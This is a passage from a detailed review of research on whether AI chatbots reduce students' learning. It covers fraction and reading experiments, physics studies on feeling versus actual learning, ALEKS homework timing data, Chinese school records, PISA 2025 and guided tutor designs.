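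The control group therefore lost many of its weakest members while the assistant group kept nearly all of its own. If everyone the researchers dropped were put back and scored zero on the test, both groups would average about 55% and the gap would disappear. That is the extreme case, since some of them would surely have solved 3/4 ÷ 1/2. Still, nobody can tell how much of the 17-point gap the assistant caused. Liu and colleagues point out this flaw and designed their next experiment to avoid it.

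### A fairer comparison

The second fraction experiment had 667 participants. Everyone first did three one-step problems alone, and the researchers kept those who got at least one right, so the assistant could no longer help anyone qualify. The researchers dropped similar shares of the two groups, 11.7% of those with the assistant and 12.9% of the others. During practice, the control group also had a side panel with worked solutions to the first three problems, which it lost before the test.

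This time the assistant group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77%. The difference is 0.20 SD (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36), or about one fewer problem solved for every five or six people. Among people who had solved all three opening problems, the assistant group solved 78% and the control group 85%. The assistant group skipped 10% of the test problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

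The third experiment used reading questions like those on the SAT, and the researchers analyzed data from 168 of its 201 participants. The table shows what happened to the test questions in all three experiments. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | Assistant | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | Control | 74% | 11% | 15% |
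| Second, fractions | Assistant | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | Control | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Third, reading | Assistant | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | Control | 89% | 1% | 10% |

The evidence that people solve fewer problems is stronger than the evidence that they give up sooner. Of the fraction experiments, only the first, which was flawed, found a clear difference in skipping. The reading experiment also found a clear difference, but it was small, and the experiment counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

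In the fraction experiments, missed practice could explain much of the loss. The first test problem was also a practice problem, and two of the three test problems included the sum 2/3 + 1/4, which had come up twice during practice. Someone who had worked out 11/12 by hand a few minutes earlier had an advantage over someone who had asked the model for the answer, even if both tried equally hard on the test.

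### Answers, hints and people who ignored the assistant

At the end of the second fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the group with the assistant how they had used it, and 61% said mainly to get answers. The pretest scores in this table are calculated from the average changes that the researchers report.

| How people used the assistant | Share of group | Pretest | Test | Skipped on test |
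|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 76% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarifications | 27% | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no assistant | – | 76% | 77% | 7% |

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the result doesn't establish that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints doesn't. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026), an essay on AI in education, largely draws that conclusion. The 37 people who ignored the assistant scored 12 points higher than the control group, though both groups had worked through every problem alone. They were probably better at fractions or more willing to work at them, and the people who asked for answers may have been less so.

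The pretest scores are some evidence against this explanation. People who asked for answers did as well on the pretest as the control group, then fell 11 points while the control group stayed level. If they had been weaker, they should have scored lower at the start. But the pretest was only three one-step problems, which are a poor guide to who will bother with a three-step problem for a fixed payment. Someone who wants to finish quickly may do the easy problems, ask for the answers to the harder ones, and skip questions once the assistant is gone. Participants also described how they had used the assistant only after the test, when they knew how hard they had found it.

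Random assignment allows a rough estimate of the effect of using the assistant. Presumably about 12% of the control group would also have ignored an assistant. If those people scored 89% too, the rest of the control group averaged about 75%, compared with 68% for people who used the assistant. On these assumptions, using it lowered scores by about seven points, but we can't tell how much of that loss came from people who wanted answers and how much from people who wanted hints.

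Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found a similar pattern with endgame puzzles in Connect Four and Othello. Their assistant would always give the best next move on request. People who asked for more moves later played worse alone (a correlation of −0.22), and people who explained more of their own thinking to the assistant played better (0.36). Li and colleagues describe these only as associations. People who already understand the position have more thoughts to explain, which could account for some of the second correlation.

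### Whether losing the assistant is the problem

People who have had instant answers for ten minutes may be annoyed at losing them and not feel like doing fractions by hand, so the low scores might reflect a bad mood. The flyingpenguin blog post *Skinner's AI* makes a strong version of this objection, comparing the experiment to conditioning an animal with a perfectly reliable reward and then taking the reward away. The post wrongly says that participants got no warning. Their instructions said that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones or when.

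In the second experiment, the control group lost a panel containing three solutions that people had already seen. Losing the panel is very different from losing an assistant that does the work, so this comparison doesn't settle the question.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people who get used to answers in seconds change their idea of how long a problem should take, so two minutes of arithmetic feels unreasonable. The other is that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of, so they give up on problems they could have solved. The first explanation resembles the annoyance theory, but annoyance would probably wear off within the hour, while a changed sense of how much work is normal could affect the next day's homework. A second test a day later would help tell them apart, and so would a control group that lost something useful, such as a calculator.

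In an experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants worked on a workplace-type problem with or without an AI assistant, then answered follow-up questions alone. Those who had used the assistant did no worse, and less educated participants did slightly better. This may be evidence that losing an assistant is not demoralizing in itself, but the questions were about the same task, so participants could still use what the assistant had told them.

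The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes, which limits what they can show. The participants were adults who had learned fractions years before, so practice mostly refreshed an old skill. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately and say that they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up or fades with regular use. This matters because a loss of 0.2 SD after each session would be trivial if it were gone by the next morning but serious if it accumulated over a school year. The experiments show a small immediate loss in unassisted performance. They don't show that anyone became a less persistent person, although Live Science wrote in the headline of *10 minutes is all it takes* (2026) that AI can "erode your motivation" in that time.

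### A physics class that felt worse and taught more

The other possible harm is that students think they have learned something when they haven't. *Calibration* is how closely people's judgments of their own knowledge match what they can do. Poorly calibrated students may stop studying too early or choose a way of studying that feels good but teaches little.

The best-known evidence from physics predates chatbots. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 149 students in introductory mechanics courses at Harvard to two rooms for two consecutive classes. In the first class, on static equilibrium (the forces on objects at rest), students in one room tried to solve sample problems in small groups before the instructor gave them the full solutions. In the other room, the instructor solved the same problems in a polished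 lecture while students listened and filled in the answers. Both rooms got the same handouts and solutions. The rooms swapped methods for the second class, on fluids.

After each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", and then took a 12-question test. Someone who hadn't seen the slides or handouts wrote the test using only a list of learning objectives. Students who had tried the problems first scored 0.46 SD higher, enough to move an average student to about the 68th percentile, but rated their own learning 0.56 SD lower.

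Deslauriers and colleagues think that students took the effort of solving problems as a sign that they were learning badly, and the smoothness of the lecture as a sign that they were learning well. A chatbot's solution to the ladder problem is usually just as smooth, so a student who follows each step easily may think she could have produced the steps herself.

This is an analogy, however, and the physics experiment was short. Each student had one class of each kind, twelve weeks into a course that was normally taught mostly through lectures, so some of the discomfort may have come from the unfamiliar format. Deslauriers and colleagues note that students can come to value this kind of class over a semester. They also tested students straight after each class, so their results don't show how long the benefit lasted.

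Students don't always feel that they learn less when they have to make more effort. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a trial with a similar crossover design, medical students felt that they had learned more in the active class. The researchers suggest that older students may be better at judging their own learning. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), people whom a language model questioned about their mistakes rated their learning 0.52 SD higher than people who only got explanations. Perhaps effort feels more worthwhile when a person or a language model responds to it.

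*Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, TheScienceBreaker's summary of the physics research for general readers, advises teachers to tell students that their struggle is a sign of deep learning. This could reassure students who dislike solving problems in class, but it is too simple as a general rule because not all struggle is productive.

### Predicting a score after using an assistant

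The Turkish students who practiced with GPT Base didn't notice that they had learned less. In an experiment in August 2026, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues tested whether telling people how they were using an assistant would help (*Designing Against Deskilling*, 2026). They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, recruited 720 adults in the United Kingdom, and analyzed data from 704 of them. Participants practiced on ten fraction problems, seeing the correct solution after each one, and then solved six new problems alone. Those with an assistant knew from the start that they would take the test without it.

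The assistant gave hints by default and the complete answer only if someone explicitly asked for it. People used it very differently. One participant worked through an entire problem, from 11/12 + 1/8 = 25/24 down to 1/12, and had the assistant check each step. Another, faced with ((3/8 ÷ 5/8) + 1/3) × 5/9, complained that it was too tough, got a hint about the first step, and asked for the answer, which is 14/27.

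The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One had no assistant, and another had the assistant alone. A third had the assistant and got feedback after every problem, a short note on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to watch for. A fourth had the assistant and a reward scheme, in which a correct answer earned 10 points with no help or only hints, 5 points after asking for an intermediate result, and 1 point after asking for the full answer. The points had no cash value. The last group had the assistant with both feedback and rewards.

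Before the test, everyone predicted how many of the six problems they would solve. The predictions in the table are each group's average score minus its average error.

| Group | Practice problems where people asked for the answer | Solved on test, out of 6 | Predicted, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Assistant only | 18% | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Assistant with feedback | 13% | 4.0 | 3.4 |
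| Assistant with reward | 15% | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Assistant with both | 10% | 3.8 | 3.3 |

People who had only the assistant solved 62% of the test problems, and people with no assistant solved 65%. This difference was not significant, but its margin of error, from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 5, includes the six-point loss that Liu and colleagues found in their second experiment. There are also reasons to expect a smaller loss here. Only 39% of the assistant-only group ever asked for a complete answer, probably in part because the assistant didn't offer one. People also knew that a test was coming and had a reason to practice for it.

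Feedback seems to have helped a little. Across the groups, people who got it asked for full answers on a smaller share of problems, by about 5 percentage points, and scored about 5 points higher on the test. The gain in scores is significant only on the planned one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction. The ordinary 95% interval runs from just below zero to 10.7 points. Even if the gain is real, it only raised scores to about the level of people who had no assistant.

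The reward did not improve scores. It made people consult the assistant less often, even though they lost no points for hints, but it did not significantly reduce requests for full answers. People in the reward group also reported more mental effort than those who got feedback.

Every group scored between half a problem and one problem higher than it had predicted, which is surprising if one expects chatbots to make people overconfident. The assistant-only group predicted a slightly higher score than the group without an assistant and got a slightly lower one. That pattern is consistent with a false sense of learning, but the groups' prediction errors did not differ significantly. Showing the correct solution after each problem probably kept predictions low, because people could see how often they had been wrong. Many adults also expect to be bad at fractions.

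Feedback did not make the predictions more accurate, so it probably didn't work by correcting people's view of their own ability. It may have worked more like a reminder. After asking for a full answer, people without feedback asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback.

University students may misjudge themselves more than these adults did. *Beyond Access* (2026), a study of an undergraduate statistics course, compared students' ratings of their own understanding with their scores on tests without help. The students were in groups that had practiced with different kinds of help. On one topic, the groups' average errors ranged from overrating by 17 points to underrating by 14. On two other topics, the groups didn't differ significantly. Students who had a guided tutor judged themselves most accurately overall.

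### Knowing better and asking anyway

Better self-knowledge might not be enough, because some learners already know that they are asking for too much help. Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers behind the Turkish trial, describes a study of chess students in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*. The students could get help from an AI whenever they wanted during training, and they told the researchers they understood that overusing it would hurt their learning. One admitted that using the option "won't win me games against humans later on". They still clicked on it in difficult positions. The gap in performance was still there weeks after the training ended.

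If temptation is the problem, making answers slightly harder to get may help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles that varied how much it cost participants to ask an AI for help. People asked more often when help was cheap. From the first unassisted round to the last, their rate of correct answers rose by 1.95 with no AI, by 1.66 when help was expensive and by 1.32 when it was cheap. This order is consistent with easy help reducing learning, but even the largest difference, between cheap help and none, was only weakly significant. In the fraction experiment with rewards, people whose points depended on how much help they asked for used the assistant less overall, but they learned no more.

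## Homework in ordinary courses since 2022

In the experiments with Turkish pupils and online volunteers, researchers decided who could use a chatbot, but students doing homework decide for themselves, often a few hours before a deadline. The experiments therefore can't settle the fourth premise, that many learners skip the work in practice. Records from ordinary courses can help, but students were copying homework long before chatbots existed, so the question is whether their behavior has changed since then.

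### Copying before chatbots

The best baseline in physics comes from introductory courses at MIT, where students submitted homework through an online tutor that recorded the time of every answer. In *Patterns, Correlates, and Reduction of Homework Copying*, Palazzo, Lee, Warnakulasooriya and colleagues (2010) estimated from these records that students had probably copied about 11% of the electronic problems. Copying increased over the semester, as each weekly deadline approached, and towards the end of each assignment. Students' ability at the start of the course predicted copying weakly or not at all. The heaviest copiers tended to start late, and Palazzo and colleagues concluded that time pressure was the immediate cause.

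Copying problems that required an algebraic answer was associated with a fall of about two standard deviations in a student's standing on similar exam problems over the semester. Such copying did not correlate significantly with gains on a test of concepts, which fits Kim and Pak's finding that solving many textbook problems does little for conceptual understanding. Students who copied more than 30% of their problems were about three times as likely to fail. After MIT changed the course format, copying fell below 3% and fewer students failed, but several things changed at once, so the drop in copying may not fully explain the drop in failures.

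Glass and Kang (2020), in *Fewer Students Are Benefiting from Doing Their Homework*, followed 2,433 students in lecture courses at Rutgers University over eleven years. In 2008, answering the homework questions correctly did not help 14% of students on the exam. By 2017, that had risen to 55%. Glass and Kang think students were increasingly looking up answers online instead of working them out. So homework was already becoming a poor guide to exam results five years before ChatGPT, and anyone who simply compares 2019 with 2025 risks blaming chatbots for an older trend.

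### Word problems and graph problems

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, dealt with this by comparing two types of problem on ALEKS, an online mathematics program that more than four million students use each year. ALEKS chooses problems according to what each student seems to know. The researchers analyzed 3.2 million learning interactions from 2015 to 2025, in courses from Grade 5 to college algebra.

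Some problems were word problems, such as finding how many liters of 20% acid and 50% acid make 30 liters of 30% acid. A student can paste the text into a chatbot and type back the answer, 20 and 10, within seconds. Other problems asked students to read a graph or plot one by moving points on the screen. A chatbot is much less convenient for these, since even a student who sends it a screenshot still has to draw any required graph herself.

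A change in the students, the curriculum or the software would probably affect both types of problem. But if students were using chatbots, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The statistical model controls for each topic's usual time and each quarter's general level, then estimates how fast the times for the two types diverged. For college topics, the logarithm of the time on word problems fell by 0.0284 per quarter relative to graph problems. Over eleven quarters, this is a relative decline of about 27% (e^(−11 × 0.0284) ≈ 0.73).

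| Students | Change in time on word problems after eleven quarters | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

Times on graph problems stayed about the same. One would expect the pattern by age if chatbots were the cause, because older students do more work unsupervised.

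These percentages are the end points of a steady decline. When the researchers instead modeled a single drop at ChatGPT's release, they estimated it at 10% for college topics and 14% for high school. The figures also don't mean that every student was working a quarter less. Because the model averages logarithms, a few very short times lower the result a lot. Suppose word problems normally take seven and a half minutes. If students started finishing one in ten of them in 20 seconds and did the rest as before, the average would fall by about 27%. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that Rismanchian and colleagues believe students who spend only seconds on a problem are lowering the averages. The evidence for the fourth premise is therefore good, but the decline could come from students skipping nearly all the work on a minority of attempts.

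### What happened under supervision

Students might have become faster at word problems for a harmless reason, such as better teaching. To check, the researchers used 12.2 million response times from the ALEKS placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take it under supervision at a testing center, and others at home.

On unsupervised tests, the time students spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems over the same eleven quarters. On supervised tests, the relative time didn't change, with a margin of error of about 3%. If students had become quicker at solving word problems, they should have been quicker on supervised tests too. This is the most convincing result in the paper, and together with the age pattern it makes chatbot use by far the most likely explanation for the shorter times.

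### The loss on later tests

Checking the fifth premise, that nothing else makes up for the skipped work, requires test scores. New college students usually take the placement test once at home, practice on ALEKS, and then take it again. About one question in thirty is an extra one that the software assigns at random, regardless of what the student seems to know. Rismanchian and colleagues used 6,698 answers to these extra questions from supervised tests between 2020 and 2025.

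Over eleven quarters, the odds of getting a word problem right (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student with a 60% chance of success has odds of 1.5, and a 25% drop lowers them to 1.125, which is a chance of about 53%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds multiplier, estimated at 0.75, runs from 0.56 to 0.98, which corresponds to a new chance between 46% and just under 60%.

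FutureEd reports that the share of correct answers on supervised word problems dropped from about 80% to about 60%, and calls this a fall of roughly 25% in the odds. But a drop from 80% to 60% would cut the odds from 4 to 1.5, a fall of more than 60%, while a 25% fall in the odds would take 80% down only to 75%.

On unsupervised tests, the odds of getting a word problem right rose by 85%, which would turn a 60% chance into about 74%. This estimate comes from only 3,223 answers, but the increase helps distinguish chatbot use from a general decline in students' ability. A general decline would have lowered scores on both supervised and unsupervised tests, while asking a chatbot during the test would raise scores only on unsupervised ones.

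The loss in supervised performance is less certain than the change in study time. The 6,698 answers cover 66 questions and 22 quarters, an average of fewer than five answers per question per quarter. The researchers shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" at random a thousand times, and about 5.6% of the shuffles produced an effect at least as large as the real one. When they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty, the figure was 2.7%. The loss is probably real, but the evidence for it is borderline.

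### What the comparison assumes

The design assumes that, without chatbots, time spent on word problems and graph problems would have changed at the same rate. This was nearly true before ChatGPT, though time on word problems was rising relative to graph problems by about 0.5% per quarter in high school and 0.7% in college. If that trend would otherwise have continued, the actual fall in study time is larger, at about 36% or 37%. The researchers warn that projecting the trend forward is risky because it may have been partly cyclical.

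A more worrying possibility is that students' reading got worse. Word problems require more reading than graph problems, and reading scores have fallen sharply in many countries, so scores on word problems in a supervised test could have fallen even without chatbots. But worse reading would not explain why scores on the same type of problem rose when students were unsupervised. Hasty reading would probably also have shortened the time students spent on supervised tests, which stayed the same. Worse reading may account for part of the 25%, but it can't easily explain the whole pattern.

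The researchers also couldn't see whether anyone used a chatbot, and they didn't follow individual students from homework to test. The study times come from school and college courses, while the test results come from students about to start college. A weak placement test result may reflect several years of high-school homework as well as a few weeks of practice on ALEKS. That would still be evidence of harm from skipped work, but the loss per hour skipped would be smaller.

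The researchers used a language model to sort the problems into two groups, and its sorting matched one researcher's on 86 of 100 sample items. Random sorting mistakes would mix the two groups and make the effects look smaller. Students' use of chatbots on graph problems would also make them look smaller.

Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth had an internship there. The company could benefit from the paper's suggestion that schools use more problems of the interactive type that ALEKS offers, but not from its implication that scores on the company's own unsupervised homework have become less trustworthy. Other researchers can request the anonymized data.

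### Chinese students before and after they started

A second large study had information on which students used chatbots. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. The students reported in a June 2025 survey when they had started using generative AI, and about 80% had started by then. The researchers compared how each user's results changed after the month they started with how results changed over the same period for students who had never started. This *difference-in-differences* method removes fixed differences between the groups, as long as the users' scores would otherwise have changed in the same way as the non-users' scores.

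Zhang (2026) reported the result in the South China Morning Post article *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth*. "A fifth" here means 20% of the average score, not a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers set the average for non-users at 100, and users' scores fell to about 80 on the monthly exams, which students took without notes.

| Outcome | Change among users | In SD |
|---|---|---|
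| Homework scores, 6–10 months after starting | +18% | +1.9 |
| Homework time per assignment | 64 to 45 minutes | |
| Monthly exams, average of all subjects | −20% | −1.4 |
| Monthly mathematics exams | −22% | −0.84 |
| High-school entrance exam, two or more years after starting | −24% | −1.5 |
| College entrance exam, two or more years after starting | −18% | −1.3 |

The loss in mathematics looks larger than the overall loss when measured in percent but smaller when measured in SD, because students' averages over seven or nine subjects vary much less than their scores in any one subject. The standard deviation is about 15 points for the averages and about 26 for mathematics alone. The mathematics figure is the better one to compare with other studies, and a loss of that size would take an average student to about the 20th percentile. The entrance exam results in the table apply only to students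 who had started using a language model at least two years earlier. Over all users, the loss on the entrance exams was about 7%.

Strömberg and colleagues think that students were mostly outsourcing their homework. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished an assignment in less than 50 minutes, faster than almost any non-user. These fast students got high homework marks and very low exam marks. Users who spent 50 to 65 minutes, as non-users did, scored about the same on exams as non-users who took equally long. Among users with above-average homework marks, those with higher homework marks tended to have lower exam marks, a more severe form of the problem that Glass and Kang described.

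Students chose how long to spend on homework, so the last comparisons don't prove that spending longer would have protected the others. The students who kept working for an hour had ordinary exam scores before they started using AI, which makes it less likely that they were just the stronger students. They may still have had stricter parents, or known better how to use a chatbot for studying.

The top third of students lost 24% on monthly exams and the bottom third lost 16%, perhaps because the stronger students had been getting more out of their homework. Students in lower secondary school lost 24%, compared with 17% in upper secondary, where teachers said they supervised more of the work. Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5%, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30%.

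### Why the Chinese estimate is hard to believe in full

The loss is unusually large. The researchers liken it to the 17% loss in the Turkish trial, but that loss was only 0.19 SD. The Chinese loss in mathematics is more than four times as large. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes compares the overall loss of 1.4 SD with the gain of 0.31 SD in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria.

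The loss of a fifth of the marks is also surprisingly large compared with the time saved. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that users did 2.2 to 2.8 fewer hours of homework per week, or 5% to 6% of 42 to 44 hours of total study. They suggest that homework is especially useful because it makes students recall what they know, that students also outsourced other work, and that students who haven't done the homework get less out of the next lesson. These explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't measure how much each one matters.

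The World Bank raises the further possibility that a family crisis might both lower a student's marks and lead her to start using AI. In parts of China, for example, many parents leave to work in distant cities. The researchers reply that only five non-users in the whole sample had a drop in marks as large as the one they estimate for the average user. This is a good reason to doubt that crises explain most of the loss, though they could explain a little of it.

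The dates are a bigger problem. The researchers give separate estimates for students who said they had started in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT was never officially available in mainland China, and Doubao, one of the chatbots these students used most, appeared only in August 2023. Yet the estimated loss after five months of use was largest in early 2023, at about 25%, and shrank to 16% by June 2025, after far better chatbots had become available.

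Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students and teachers were adapting. But it seems unlikely that many teenagers could have outsourced homework in up to nine subjects in the winter of 2022. Some may have misremembered when they started, but a start date that is too early should make the losses in the first months look smaller, because the student wasn't using AI yet. The early estimates therefore suggest that the method partly measures something other than the effect of chatbots.

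The county's results point in the same direction as those of the Turkish trial and the ALEKS study, and the large gap between homework and exam marks is strong evidence of outsourcing. The estimated size of the loss is much less reliable. A similar study in another county, using chatbot records instead of remembered dates, would help a great deal.

### What PISA 2025 found

PISA is a test of 15-year-olds in dozens of countries, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In the 2025 round, 46% of students in OECD countries said they use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that about one in five use AI for schoolwork almost every day. According to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns*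 (2026), 14% never or almost never use it for schoolwork, and the share is almost 40% in Japan and 4% in Vietnam.

Hong (2026) reports in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* that, for several common tasks such as summarizing assigned reading, students who used AI between about once a month and twice a week had higher average science scores than those who used it rarely or almost daily. Weekly users scored about the same as non-users once the OECD had accounted for family background, and almost-daily users scored lower.

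Rare users did worse than weekly users, the opposite of what we would expect if chatbots simply did more harm the more people used them. This suggests that the groups differ in other ways. A student may use a chatbot every evening because she is struggling in science, while a curious student may use one now and then to explore a topic. The OECD writes that the relationships "do not necessarily imply a negative impact of AI use on science performance". Hong's article nevertheless opens by reporting that PISA found AI had led to lower test scores.

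Mathematics scores in OECD countries fell by 22 points between 2015 and 2025, which the OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* equates to about a year of learning. But most of that decade came before ChatGPT, and scores had been falling since well before 2015. PISA tests each student once, so it can't show whether a student's science got better or worse after she started using a chatbot. The test is useful mainly for showing how common chatbots have become.

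### What students say they do

Surveys of cheating are hard to interpret. Rismanchian and colleagues review studies of American high schools in which the share of students who admitted to cheating was already high before ChatGPT and has barely changed since. Other surveys, using methods that make embarrassing behavior easier to admit, found that 20% to 34% of college students had used AI to cheat, but did not show how often.

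Students also under-report copying and AI use. In an anonymous survey at MIT, they reported about a third less copying than computer records showed. In an earlier study by Rismanchian of 70 undergraduates, more than half of the students whose records showed clear signs of AI use denied it. Those students were doing written work for a philosophy course, so the rate may be different for mathematics.

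Physics students were more candid when researchers asked about specific uses rather than cheating. O'Brien, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Skepticism vs. Convenience*, surveyed mostly first-year physics majors at Virginia Tech while their teachers were out of the room. Of the 52 who answered every main question, 60% used language models at least once a week for hints, 58% for explanations of concepts, and 50% for solutions to problems.

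The researchers also asked how often students should use a model for each purpose to learn best. By their own estimates, 53% used a model too often for solutions, and 59% used one too rarely to generate extra practice problems. When asked about their reasons, 71% agreed that they would turn to a model because it was more convenient than office hours, and 65% because of deadlines. Only 15% thought a model was more helpful than an instructor when they were stuck.

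This resembles the copying at MIT, which also got worse as deadlines approached. Many of these students seem to know, as the chess students did, that asking for solutions is a poor way to learn, and to do it anyway when they run out of time. An extra office hour may do little for a student who starts the assignment at eleven at night.

O'Brien and colleagues then had the class use a chatbot of their choice to learn to solve a Doppler problem. The Doppler effect is the change in the frequency of a sound when its source or the listener moves. Students calculated the frequency heard by a listener moving towards a stationary source, and nearly all got it right. Most rated their understanding at 7 or more out of 10. Then they had to solve a problem with a moving source and a stationary listener, using their notes but no chatbot, and most got it wrong.

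A sound's pitch changes by different amounts depending on whether the listener or the source moves, though the two cases look interchangeable. If a source emits 1,000 sound waves per second and sound travels at 340 meters per second, a listener moving towards the source at 34 meters per second meets the waves 10% more often and hears 1,100 hertz. If the source moves towards the listener at that speed instead, its movement shortens the distance between waves from 34 centimeters to 30.6, and the listener hears 340 ÷ 0.306, or about 1,111 hertz. A student who had learned only the formula for a moving listener would get 1,100 hertz in both cases. She would have to understand why the formula works to notice that it doesn't apply to a moving source.

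No other group learned the topic from a teacher or a textbook, so the exercise can't show that the chatbots caused the mistake. Students might have made the same one after a good lecture on moving listeners. The exercise does show that most students in a class of physics majors felt sure of a method that they couldn't adapt a few minutes later, even though the teachers had told them to expect a second problem and to ask follow-up questions.

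After the exercise and some teaching about how language models work, 88% of those who answered a second survey agreed that help from a model can give false confidence, up from 58%. The share who said they asked for solutions too often rose from 53% to 75%. Fewer students took the second survey, and it was anonymous, so some of the change may come from differences in who responded. The surveys didn't measure whether anyone asked for fewer solutions the following week.

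Mathematics students report using chatbots just as widely. Kontorovich and Wallach cite a survey from March 2025 in which 91% of almost 700 students in Ireland said they used generative AI for mathematics. In their own records of linear algebra homework, ten of the 15 students who completed all three tasks changed their main way of using the chatbot between tasks, for example from having it solve the problem to having it explain something or check an idea. The same student may therefore look for answers in one assignment and for understanding in the next, depending partly on the task the teacher sets.

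## Tutors designed to make students do the work

Many of the Virginia Tech physics students admitted that they asked chatbots for solutions more often than was good for them. A guided tutor removes that choice. In the Turkish trial, GPT Tutor avoided the harm that GPT Base caused, but students learned no more with it than with a textbook. Researchers have also compared guided tutors with alternatives ranging from printed answers to human teachers in Britain, Germany, China, Sierra Leone and the United States.

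### Hidden instructions and stored solutions

Hundreds of British secondary schools use Eedi, an online mathematics platform whose multiple-choice questions match each wrong option to a common misconception. Eedi and Google tested a tutor on the platform that ran on LearnLM, a Google model trained further for teaching. Their report, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), includes the tutor's full instructions.

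When a student picks a wrong option, the platform fills in a template with the question, her answer, an explanation of the likely mistake and the correct solution. The template also includes instructions for the model to write short messages, ask one question at a time and never give the answer. If her predicted score is below 50%, the platform adds an instruction to use brief, simple language, and if it is 80% or more, an instruction to help with more advanced ideas.

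For example, suppose a student is told that a woman weighs 800 newtons on the surface of a planet of uniform density, and has to find her weight at the bottom of a shaft that goes halfway to the center. The student remembers that gravity gets four times stronger when the distance halves, and answers 3,200 newtons. An ordinary chatbot would tell the student that the answer is 400 newtons and explain why.

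A guided tutor already has the answer, 400 newtons, in its instructions, perhaps with a note that students forget how much of the planet is now above the woman. The pulls from the rock farther from the center than she is cancel, so only the rock closer to the center affects her weight. The tutor might therefore ask how much of the planet's mass that is. If the student says half, the tutor asks the student to compare the volumes of two spheres, one with twice the radius of the other. The larger has eight times the volume, so only an eighth of the mass pulls on the woman. Halving her distance from the center makes the pull of that mass four times as strong, so she weighs half as much as at the surface, or 400 newtons.

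Before the student leaves, the tutor could ask about a shaft that goes three quarters of the way to the center. The mass pulling on the woman there is 1/64 as large, but each kilogram pulls 16 times as strongly because she is four times closer to the center, so she weighs 200 newtons. The student may then notice, without being told, that weight falls in proportion to the distance from the center.

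The stored solution matters because a model that has to solve the problem itself can make a mistake and mislead the student, as the Carnegie Mellon chatbot did when it swapped r and s. Asking one question at a time keeps the tutor from giving away the plan. If its first message had told the student to find the enclosed mass, compare volumes and then apply the inverse-square law, she would have had only arithmetic left to do.

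A student's attempt shows the tutor which mistake to work on. A student who compares the areas of the spheres instead of their volumes thinks that a quarter of the mass counts and gets 800 newtons, the same as on the surface. She needs a different question from the student who got 3,200. *aiPlato* (Dange, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who confused area with volume in a similar gravity problem. The software marked the two lines where the error occurred and gave a hint, but not the answer.

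### How students can still get the answer

A determined student can get around these rules in several ways. She can send guesses until the tutor accepts one, as many of the Turkish students did. She can keep saying she is stuck and asking for the next step until the tutor has in effect written out the solution. Or she can ask for a worked example about a woman who weighs 600 newtons, see that the answer is 300, and halve the 800 in her own problem.

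Some tutors make it even easier to skip the work. A chatbot at the University of Göttingen was instructed to discuss each question until the student typed "continue", so a student could type that every time and never answer anything.

Teachers can discourage shortcuts by deducting credit for them. In a mechanics course at the University of Texas at Arlington that used aiPlato, a physics homework platform, students who opened the full solution to a problem got only 10% of the credit. Students who used any other support tool, from a hint to the complete next step, lost 25%. The equal penalty is an odd choice, because it gives students no grade incentive to take a hint rather than the whole step. Instructors can change these settings.

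Students who used aiPlato more heavily scored about 0.81 SD higher on the final exam than lighter users, after adjusting for earlier grades. But the assignments were optional extra credit, so the heavier users were probably more diligent students, and Dange and colleagues don't claim the software caused the gap. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with the company. One of them is Louis Deslauriers, who led the Harvard study of how much students feel they learn.

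Instructions can't stop a student from opening an ordinary chatbot in another tab, so trials in supervised classrooms probably show guided tutors at their best.

### An AI tutor against active learning at Harvard

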